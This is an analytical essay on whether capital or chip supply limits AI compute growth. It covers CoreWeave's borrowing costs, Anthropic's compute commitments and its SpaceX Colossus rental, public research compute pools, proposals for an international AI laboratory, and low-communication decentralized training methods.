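In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Cloud executives have argued the opposite in *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article in The Information that draws on a panel with Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies borrow to buy chips that they rent out, so they would benefit from easier borrowing.

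Their own remarks support the title less than one would expect. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said capital markets will always have money to build for customers with investment-grade credit. Charles Fisher of Lambda complained that lenders write chips off too early and underestimate how many customers there are. He also said the trouble can be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because customers appear much faster than anyone can build a data center.

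CoreWeave's borrowing costs support Robbins's view. The company sold bonds in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls. In late November, CoreWeave's 2032 bonds traded below 75 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 16.7%, and another of its bonds yielded 18%. The price of default insurance on its debt implied a more than 70% chance that the company would default within five years. That figure overstates the chance because the price also includes compensation for taking the risk, but prices this high are typical of a company in serious trouble.

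The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reported that, over the same days, CoreWeave's banks offered investors a six-year, $4.3 billion loan at 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate. Early discussions had put the full yield at 7% to 7.5%, less than half what the bonds paid. UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* reports that investors ordered more than $10 billion of the loan, and that CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion at the lower rate of 3 points over the benchmark.

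The loan was cheap because a separate company owns the chips and Meta has contracted to use them. The loan's buyers depend mostly on Meta paying its bills, whereas holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds depend on CoreWeave surviving. Investors were worried about CoreWeave but still willing to finance the chips. The high interest on its ordinary bonds makes it very expensive for CoreWeave to build capacity before it has a customer, but does not slow projects that Meta or Microsoft have already signed for.

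Volta had a strong customer but no track record. Its banks first hoped to sell the $5 billion loan at a yield of about 11%. They ended up offering interest of 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark and a price of 95 cents on the dollar, which raised the yield, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors*. The loan had no credit rating, which put off the funds that buy most loans of this kind.

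Yet the project went ahead. Anthropic will pay Volta $10 billion over six years, or about $1.67 billion a year. If Volta repays the loan in six equal yearly payments, each would be about $1.18 billion at 11% interest, compared with about $1.01 billion at the 5.75% that investors accepted on Anthropic's Broadcom-backed notes. The higher rate cuts what Volta has left for the building, power, staff and profit by about a quarter, but Anthropic gets the same chips in the same month.

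### How much AI debt investors will hold

High interest rates can limit borrowing, but investors may also refuse to lend more at any rate. For example, a bond fund with $100 billion might cap its holdings in any one company at 3%. Once it holds $3 billion of Amazon's bonds, it can't buy more, however good the terms. Inc. Russia (2026), summarising a November 2026 Goldman Sachs report, explains that funds cap their exposure to single borrowers and to whole industries, so even healthy companies may find borrowing more expensive.

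Goldman counted $687 billion of AI-related debt issued worldwide from January to November 3, 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI-related debt exposure touches USD 687 billion as financing commitments mount*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle issued $296 billion of it, more than the $250 billion Goldman had forecast for the full year. The bank called market saturation "the most binding constraint" on further AI debt, but developers have other sources of money.

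Other counts differ. The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* cites LSEG data that put the same five companies' bond sales at more than $370.7 billion, about a fifth of American investment-grade issuance. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects just over $305 billion for the year, or around 8% of issuance by investment-grade companies. These totals vary too much to show exactly how close the market is to its limit.

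Earlier warnings of strain in the bond market came too soon. According to 赵 in *AI债务泡沫要破了*, a Goldman trader thought in July that $25 billion of new AI bonds was enough to strain the market, down from $75 billion earlier. Companies then announced five deals worth $67 billion in the weeks after October 29, and investors bought the debt. Victoria Fernandez, a bond manager at Crossmark, told Reuters that heavily oversubscribed sales show the market has absorbed it. Investors did want more compensation for the risk, and the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt rose 76% in a month.

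The large cloud companies may have less room to borrow in 2027. Goldman's strategists estimated in July that these companies could add about $510 billion of debt before they owed as much as the big American banks. Goldman now expects them to issue $440 billion in 2027 alone. The banks' debt is only a rule-of-thumb limit, and part of the new debt will replace old bonds, but two more years at that pace would take the companies well past that limit.

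If the bond market closed, the large cloud companies would continue building, but their capital spending would stop growing. Goldman expects bonds to pay for 35% of that spending in 2027, and UBS expects the total to be $1.3 trillion, up 38% from its estimate of $940 billion for 2026. Without any bonds, and with nothing to replace them, about $845 billion would remain, 10% less than the 2026 estimate.

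The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, is mainly about how financial trouble could spread. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", with connections that make stress more likely to spread. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), a year earlier, expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to supply about half of more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure over five years. According to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, the Bank has since found that some private credit funds have become more selective about data centers, and that trouble at one firm can affect the terms for similar projects. If lenders react in this way, a default at CoreWeave could delay a data center whose own customer is financially sound.

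### Anthropic's bills and its cash

Anthropic's confidential filing listed at least $518 billion of computing commitments. The amounts that Observer gives for each supplier add up to that total.

| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Largely non-cancelable |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Non-cancelable, to 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | To 2036 |
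| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancelable at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | To 2033 |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Chips and servers |

About 80% of the company's obligations were non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The SpaceX agreement makes up most of the rest. UA.News reports that the updated prospectus, with results to the end of September 2026, put the commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045. It is unclear whether 80% of this larger sum is also fixed.

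Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, but only about $70 billion is due within twelve months. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, and its November share sales added about $105 billion. It could pay the coming year's commitments more than three times over without earning anything.

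Those share sales took place in a bad market, with the Nasdaq index down more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU. Anthropic still priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they ended their first day at $97.17. It also raised the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million, Israel National News reports. Chips and power will almost certainly be scarcer than money for Anthropic over the next year. That is less certain for later years, because the commitments assume that revenue keeps growing.

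If two press reports from early December 2026 are right, money could soon limit OpenAI, while Anthropic has cash it cannot turn into chips fast enough. The German investor page *CoreWeave Aktie* relays both reports. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was missing its quarterly revenue target by almost 20%, with annualized revenue stuck at around $50 billion. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and expected to use up $45 billion of cash in the year. Any chips OpenAI gave up would go to Anthropic or another buyer, so AI as a whole would lose much less compute than OpenAI would.

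### If credit contracts

A general loss of confidence would be more serious than one company's difficulties. First, new loans would become expensive or unavailable. Lenders who release money in stages might also withhold the next payment if a borrower had broken the loan's conditions. CoreWeave's Meta-linked loan is safer in this respect because the money goes into an escrow account that CoreWeave draws on as it buys chips. Sites without this kind of arrangement would open late or stay half built.

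Some of the chips already in use would go to new tenants or owners. OpenAI accounts for up to $22.4 billion of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion of orders. If OpenAI could not pay, CoreWeave would have to find other tenants quickly, probably at lower rents, and a developer with as much cash as Anthropic could expand cheaply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, new owners bought bankrupt companies' fibre-optic cables at a fraction of their cost and used them for years. AI chips age much faster than cables, so buyers would have less time to benefit.

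The world's stock of compute would keep growing even while spending fell. Sales of compute have risen 2.5-fold a year, so all the compute sold so far amounts to about 1.7 times the latest year's sales. If spending fell 10%, as in the case without bonds, and compute per dollar improved at its usual 1.49 times a year, the next year's sales would be about 1.34 times the last year's and the total stock would grow by about 80%. Even if sales of compute halved, the stock would grow by 30%.

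A leading developer's compute has grown faster than the world's partly because its share has risen. If a contraction stopped that, its growth might fall from fivefold a year to about twofold. Under the rule that the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of research compute, a four-month doubling time would then stretch to about nine months:

4 months × log 5 / log 2 ≈ 9.3 months

The length of the contraction matters as much as its depth. If growth slows to twofold for a year, a developer makes about five months of normal progress and ends the year about seven months behind.

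| Yearly growth of research compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time lost in a one-year contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4 months | None |
| 3 times | 5.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 2 times | 9.3 months | 6.8 months |
| 1.5 times | 15.9 months | 9 months |

A funding contraction would cause a shorter delay if AI systems were already doing much of the research, since that work would continue on existing chips. A developer could also move compute from free users to experiments, or rent machines that failed companies left behind. The best-funded developer might hardly slow down, and the date when the first company reaches a capability depends more on that developer than on the average one. But weaker models would bring in less revenue, and chipmakers with fewer orders might postpone their next factories, so a short contraction could still limit the compute available several years later.

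The table also assumes that compute would otherwise have kept growing fivefold a year. If longer lead times were going to cut that to 2.6-fold anyway, the horizon would be doubling every 6.8 months. A year of twofold growth would then delay the developer by about three months instead of seven, because physical limits would have caused most of the slowdown even with unlimited credit.

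## Sharing compute between companies and through public programmes

When one company rents chips to another, the world's supply of chips doesn't grow, but the deal can make a capability arrive sooner, because the new user may be closer to reaching it or may use machines that the owner had left idle. Renting is also faster than building a new gigawatt site, which takes about two years. In 2026, Anthropic arranged to use a competitor's data center within a month. Governments also share compute by buying machines and giving researchers time on them.

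### Anthropic moves into Colossus 1

xAI, the Elon Musk company that is now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for Grok, its rival to Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the size as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The chips are a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, equal to about 300,000 H100s by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

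SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the machines came into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds that either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. By then the deal also included part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site, bringing the total to about 325,000 chips, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

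That comes to about $3,850 a month for each chip, or $5.27 an hour. Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 an hour when it estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 in 2024. Some of the Memphis chips are faster than those in that estimate, but Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

The two companies then enlarged the deal several times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX published in June with those Anthropic published in October, by which time there were two agreements with different dates.

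| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic could pay in total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

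Musk wrote on X that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX also told the American securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers". If that is true, another customer would soon have taken the chips if Anthropic had not. SpaceX had a reason to make the claim, because a company that depends heavily on one contract may have to publish that contract. But later events support the claim. SpaceX has since rented chips to Google and to the start-up Reflection AI, and held talks with Microsoft over the summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

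### What each side gained

Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in 2026 but was growing at a rate that would make it 80 times bigger, its chief executive Dario Amodei said at the time. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* describes months of complaints about outages and usage limits. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for paying subscribers and removed the tighter limits for busy hours.

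Most of the new capacity was for serving customers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. This also helped research indirectly, because serving customers from Colossus 1 frees compute for experiments elsewhere in Anthropic's shared pool.

Colossus 1 directly gained Anthropic less than two months. Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 300,000 from Colossus 1 added at most 30%. If compute grows fivefold a year, 30% more compute puts a developer just under two months ahead. Anthropic's other suppliers had delivered more chips by May, so the actual gain was smaller.

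The enlarged deal matters more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute bill, and SpaceX received $5.0 billion from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that neither company's filing connects the two sums. If they are the same money, and SpaceX's compute costs twice as much as the same compute elsewhere, then SpaceX would supply about a third of Anthropic's compute. Losing that third without replacing it would set Anthropic back about three months.

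Either company might end the arrangement in 2027. Anthropic intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased data centers open. If SpaceX gave notice first, Anthropic could lose the chips before the replacements arrived, since it expects to pay for nearly all of its $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027. But SpaceX would give up $3.1 billion a month, and in November Musk expected Anthropic to keep renting and to want much more.

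The deal gave SpaceX income from idle equipment shortly before it sold shares to the public. Colossus used less than half of its computing capacity during 2025, according to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half of its revenue from renting compute to those two companies.

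SpaceX also had a technical reason to rent out Colossus 1 in particular. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away because of connection delays, ageing network equipment and the mixture of chip types. In a large training run, thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, and the slowest ones hold up the rest. A finished model can answer a user from a small group of chips that works separately from other groups. So Colossus 1 was probably worth more to a company short of inference capacity than to one that wanted to train a large model across several sites.

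### What a transfer is worth in months

When compute is growing fivefold a year, a developer that doubles its compute by renting moves ahead by one doubling time, or about five months. The gain is one-time, and the developer loses it if the rental ends and it finds no replacement.

Renting out chips also slows the seller down. If one of two developers with equal compute rents half of its chips to the other, the buyer has 1.5 times as much compute as before and moves forward three months, while the seller has half as much and falls back five. The effect on the date when somebody first reaches a given capability depends on which developer was ahead, since one can lead even when both have the same number of chips.

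| Seller's position before the deal | First arrival of the capability |
|---|---|
| Behind the buyer, or level with it | 3 months sooner |
| 2 months ahead | 1 month sooner |
| 4 months ahead | 1 month later |

In the last case, the leader gives up its lead by selling compute. The buyer speeds up by three months but started four months behind, so it arrives a month later than the seller would have without the deal. The table assumes that the seller was using all of its chips. If half of them were idle, renting those out would not slow the seller's research, and the whole three months would be a gain.

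SpaceX belongs in the first row. In August 2026 Musk renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and he told engineers that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. In November the president of SpaceX's AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic. Colossus 1 was nearly half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025, but the filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

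SpaceX has since cut some of its own work, ending its AI companions project in September and disbanding the 60-person team behind its image and video generator in November. It is hard to tell how much the rentals contributed to these cuts, and neither project was close to the research that automates coding. The rent also gives SpaceX a reason to build more data centers and some of the money to do so, which could add to the world's compute later in the decade.

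### Other developers that rent from rivals

OpenAI rents compute from Google, whose Gemini models compete with ChatGPT. Microsoft was OpenAI's only compute supplier until it gave up that exclusive right in January 2025, and OpenAI signed with Google later that year. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies that pay to use Gemini. The compute OpenAI gained may therefore have come partly from Google's other customers and only partly from its researchers.

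According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies it rents compute from could put their own needs first in a shortage, and could learn about its plans from the compute it requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both spread the risk by using several cloud companies.

Google has also agreed to rent compute from SpaceX. It will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30 billion in all, if SpaceX delivers the capacity on the agreed terms. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Its decision to rent from a competitor strongly suggests that chips in operating data centres were scarcer than money. Google may use some of the rented capacity to serve its cloud customers, who include Anthropic and OpenAI.

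Reflection AI's deal is much smaller. The company, which plans to release models that anyone can download and modify, pays SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia GB300 chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute*. It had not yet released a frontier model when it signed. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) suggests that the extra capacity could let it compete more directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. That would narrow the gap between the leaders and everyone else, but it would make new capabilities arrive sooner only if Reflection found something the leaders had missed and the leaders then used it.

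### How much compute could still move

Sharing can speed up the leading developers only while others hold chips that those developers could take over. Epoch AI estimated how many such chips there were at the end of 2025, but warned that the figures are more tentative than its usual data.

| Developer | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
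| xAI | 0.6 million to 0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | Somewhat under 2 million |
| Meta's frontier AI laboratory | Roughly 1 million |
| World total in operation | About 16 million |

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. The figures for Google and Meta rest on a guess that about half of each parent company's chips are used for frontier work, while the rest are used to serve other customers or to select the posts and advertisements people see. The world total assumes that chips go into service three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the leading developers' share rises.

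The five together had about 40% of the world's working AI compute, or perhaps nearly half. Taking over every other chip would have multiplied their compute by 2 to 2.5. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a one-time gain equal to five to seven months of growth. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined share of 15% to 20%, so the same step would have gained them 12 to 14 months.

Frontier developers won't get all of the compute that other companies use. Meta does not want to switch off the systems that sell its advertising, and companies that use AI for drug design or robotics will outbid a frontier developer for some chips. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026. Each further chip will probably cost more, because the users who value their chips least will give them up first.

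The reserve could run down within a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. They hold 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. After that, they can grow little faster than the industry as a whole. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

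### Public pools of compute

Most university researchers can't afford to rent hundreds of chips. Several governments therefore run shared pools in which applicants ask for machine time instead of money.

The American pool is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation opened as a pilot in January 2024. Government agencies contribute time on their supercomputers, and companies donate cloud credits and access to models. Applicants write a proposal of a few pages describing the project and how much computing it needs. Reviewers judge whether the work fits the pilot's aims, whether the team can do it and whether any available machine suits it. Staff then give the project hours on a particular system, usually to use within a year. The first 35 projects, in May 2024, included work on detecting deepfakes, AI safety and medical diagnosis. By the autumn of 2025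 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams.

The European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. Each combines a supercomputer with staff who help researchers and small companies use it. Start-ups can apply for up to 5,000 chip-hours to try the system out, for up to 50,000 through a procedure that takes only days, or for more through a full review by outside experts. Using 50,000 chip-hours is equivalent to running about 69 chips for a month. On H100s running at 40% of their peak, that gives roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of a training run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days. This is far too little to train a frontier model, but plenty to adapt an existing model to a new task.

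Britain's AI Research Resource began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Applicants can get small allocations quickly or compete for larger ones in themed calls. Projects include medical imaging, drug discovery and AI research. Public pools depend on politics as well as engineering. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing, including £500 million for this programme. Five months later it announced a plan to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

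The table gives the size of the public machines in H100 equivalents, calculated by dividing each machine's peak speed by that of an H100. A planned European "gigafactory" would have around 100,000 of the latest chips, each assumed to do the work of 2.5 H100s.

| Pool or company | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot at its launch | About 4,000 | 0.2% |
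| UK AI Research Resource, mid-2025 | About 6,300 | 0.4% |
| JUPITER in Germany, Europe's largest AI supercomputer in 2025 | About 24,000 | 1.4% |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 250,000 | 15% |
| Colossus 1 | About 300,000 | 18% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | About 1.7 million | 100% |

If all three existing public pools in the table had gone to OpenAI, its compute would have risen by 2%, which is worth four or five days. Adding 2% of OpenAI's compute to the pools would have doubled them.

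The planned expansions don't close the gap. A twentyfold expansion over five years means compute grows about 1.8-fold a year, while OpenAI's has been growing about fourfold a year. If OpenAI kept up that pace, it would have around 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and a gigafactory that opened then would have less than 1% of that. The European Commission wants four or five gigafactories, with companies paying most of the cost, so part of their capacity will probably go to commercial developers instead of academics.

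The better argument that public compute speeds up AI is that it lets more researchers develop new methods. In 2022 researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, which reorders one of the main calculations in a language model so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. They tested it on machines with eight chips, and developers throughout the industry adopted it. A pool that gives hundreds of teams a few dozen chips each could produce more work of this kind, and every developer could use the results. But some methods prove useful only in very large models, and a team with 69 chips for a month could not find those.

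Few studies have measured how access to compute affects research output. *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2015) compared American university departments with and without a powerful computer on campus. It found that the machines made departments of chemistry, physics and civil engineering more productive, but not departments of computer science. The study predates AI research's need for large numbers of chips, so it may understate the benefit today. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become scarcer in the fields that use the most compute, especially large general-purpose models. A lack of chips may be holding academics back, though higher salaries in industry could also explain this.

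What applicants work on may affect the date of advanced AI more than how many compute hours they get. A project on diagnosing cancer hardly affects the date, while one on training models more efficiently could bring it forward slightly. Work on testing models for dangerous behaviour might make developers more willing to release their next model, or give a government grounds to stop its release.

### A joint international laboratory

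CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, has let European countries share machines that none of them would have built alone. Since at least 2017, when the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested it in the *New York Times*, people have proposed a "CERN for AI", in which several states would pay for one laboratory and its compute. Some supporters want to speed up AI research outside the large companies, while others want states to control the most advanced systems and, if necessary, delay them.

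In March 2023, LAION, a German non-profit group that publishes open data for training AI, petitioned for a public facility with about 100,000 advanced chips, whose models anyone could inspect and use. If those chips had been H100s, the facility would have matched OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2023 but had 6% of it at the end of 2025. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a larger laboratory in *Building CERN for AI* (2025), with a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. At Epoch AI's price of $44 billion a gigawatt, the whole budget would pay for less than one gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

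A laboratory like this speeds up AI only if it adds to the money and chips that companies would have used, which is unlikely while chips are scarce. It would also have to hire people whom companies pay extremely well, and build fast. The Large Hadron Collider first ran in 2008, 14 years after CERN's members approved it. A physics machine is still useful after such a delay, but an AI cluster that opened even four years after approval would start far behind the private ones.

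Advocates of control fear that companies racing each other will build something dangerous. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later led the British government's AI taskforce, proposed in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that the most powerful systems be developed only inside one highly secure facility. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worked out a similar plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a ban on everyone else, but narrower AI systems would stay legal.

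Under this proposal, the ban would slow AI development, and the banned work could continue in the laboratory. States would need to know where the world's large clusters are and what they are running, and the countries that make and own most of the chips would all have to join. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not address whether a ban is politically feasible. If the United States or China stayed out, the members would fear falling behind and would press their laboratory to hurry.

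Even with full membership, pooling could speed up AI development, which its supporters want to slow. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimate had about 6.4 million H100-equivalents between them, 3.7 times as many as OpenAI alone. A laboratory that ran all of these chips as one project would start almost ten months ahead of OpenAI on compute, and it would also save compute by not repeating the same experiments in five places. States would have only one project to control, but it would be the best-equipped in the world. They would slow development only if the members had agreed beforehand on when to stop, and if no single member could make the laboratory continue.

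*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a more modest design, an "AI Safety Project" that would give safety researchers shared compute and access to leading models while companies went on building them. This avoids most of these conditions, since it requires neither a ban nor a frontier-sized cluster. But companies would have to let outsiders study their most valuable models, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need checking.

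## Pooling computers over the internet to train one model

Public pools depend on government-bought supercomputers, but some start-ups want to train models without them. Their software links machines with many different owners over ordinary internet connections to train a single model. If such a pool grew as large as a frontier developer's clusters, a group without loans, leases or a gigawatt site could build advanced AI. The largest pooled run so far used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run.

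### Why training needs constant exchange

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicts it, and calculate how to change every parameter to improve the prediction. When many chips share the work, each group of chips keeps its own copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups then average their proposed changes before the next step so that their copies stay identical. Each group proposes one change per parameter, so it must send as many numbers as the model has parameters.

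Inside a data center, special cables carry this traffic fast enough that the chips hardly wait. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out the wait over home connections for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. A typical home connection uploads 60 million bits a second. Each change takes up 32 bits, and every machine has to send a full set and receive one:

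2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits a second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange would finish within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

### Sending less, and less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

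1. Every machine starts the round with the same copy of the model.
2. Each machine trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for up to 500 steps.
3. It then compares its parameters with those it started from. The difference is the combined effect of all its steps.
4. The machines exchange these differences, average them and apply the average to the starting copy, which gives everyone the same model for the next round.

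With 500 steps between exchanges, the 5,000 years shrink to about ten. The copies drift apart during each round, so the result differs from that of ordinary training, but performance fell only slightly in the DiLoCo experiments.

Ten years is still far too long, so newer methods also shorten each message. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the start-up Covenant AI did this for a model with 72 billion parameters. Each machine divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. It rounds these to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits instead of 32. The receiver also needs to know where each change belongs, and a position among 4,096 takes 12 bits. The sums for one block are:

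uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

compressed: 64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The message is therefore about 146 times shorter. Covenant's machines also exchanged changes only every 30 steps, so they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full messages at every step. Most of that data was positions. In theory a better code could cut each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to this slowed the system too much.

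Each message leaves out more than 98% of the changes, and training would suffer if they were lost for good. So every machine stores what it did not send, including the rounding errors, and adds 95% of it to its changes in the next round. Suppose training changes a parameter by 0.3 in every round, but only changes above 1 are large enough to be among the 64. The stored amount grows from 0.3 to 0.59 and then 0.86, and in the fourth round it reaches 1.11 and is sent. Small changes that persist are therefore sent late, and changes that switch direction from round to round mostly cancel out.

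In each round, Covenant's machines computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging compressed messages of about 2 gigabytes each, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the download speeds Lidin and colleagues give, which are at most 500 megabits a second. At that speed, downloading a message from each of 19 other participants would take about ten minutes. The participants probably had much faster connections, as machines in data centers usually do.

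### Splitting the model between machines

In DiLoCo and its successors, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz, who works for a competing project, Macrocosmos, objects that almost nobody can join a run on those terms.

The alternative is to give each machine only part of the model. A language model passes text through a series of layers, so one machine can hold the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each machine sends its intermediate results to the next, and the last one measures the error and sends corrections back along the same route. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, dividing its 32 layers into seven sections.

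The machines now have to exchange intermediate results for every piece of text. For a passage of 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words), Pluralis-8B produces 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between sections, or 671 million bits in all. A 200-megabit-per-second connection needs more than three seconds to carry them. Avraham and colleagues therefore built the layers so that the part of the results that changes during training can vary in only about 51 directions instead of 5,120. The sender transmits 51 numbers per token, and the receiver can reconstruct the rest exactly. This cuts the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds. The restriction gives the layers less freedom and leaves the model with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for the same design without it.

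Several machines hold a copy of each section, and these copies also diverge. Every 20 steps, the machines average 5% of the parameters across these copies, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. The averaging runs in the background, so no machine has to wait for it.

Splitting a model across computers should become easier as models grow. If a layer becomes twice as wide, it sends twice as much data but does four times as much computing, so the connection is idle more of the time. However, a larger model may also need to be split into more sections, and each extra boundary between sections adds a delay.

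### What the pooled runs produced

Four runs show how far each method has progressed. The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B are estimates based on the standard rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Machines working at one time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14, with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
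| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 17 on average, each with at least eight B200s | About 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | About 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48, each with one A100 | About 7 × 10^20 FLOP |

The company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1 and admitted only contributors it had approved. The machines trained alone for 38 minutes at a time, then took about eight minutes to exchange results. The model scored only 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute, so the low score probably reflects the small training run more than any damage from pooling.

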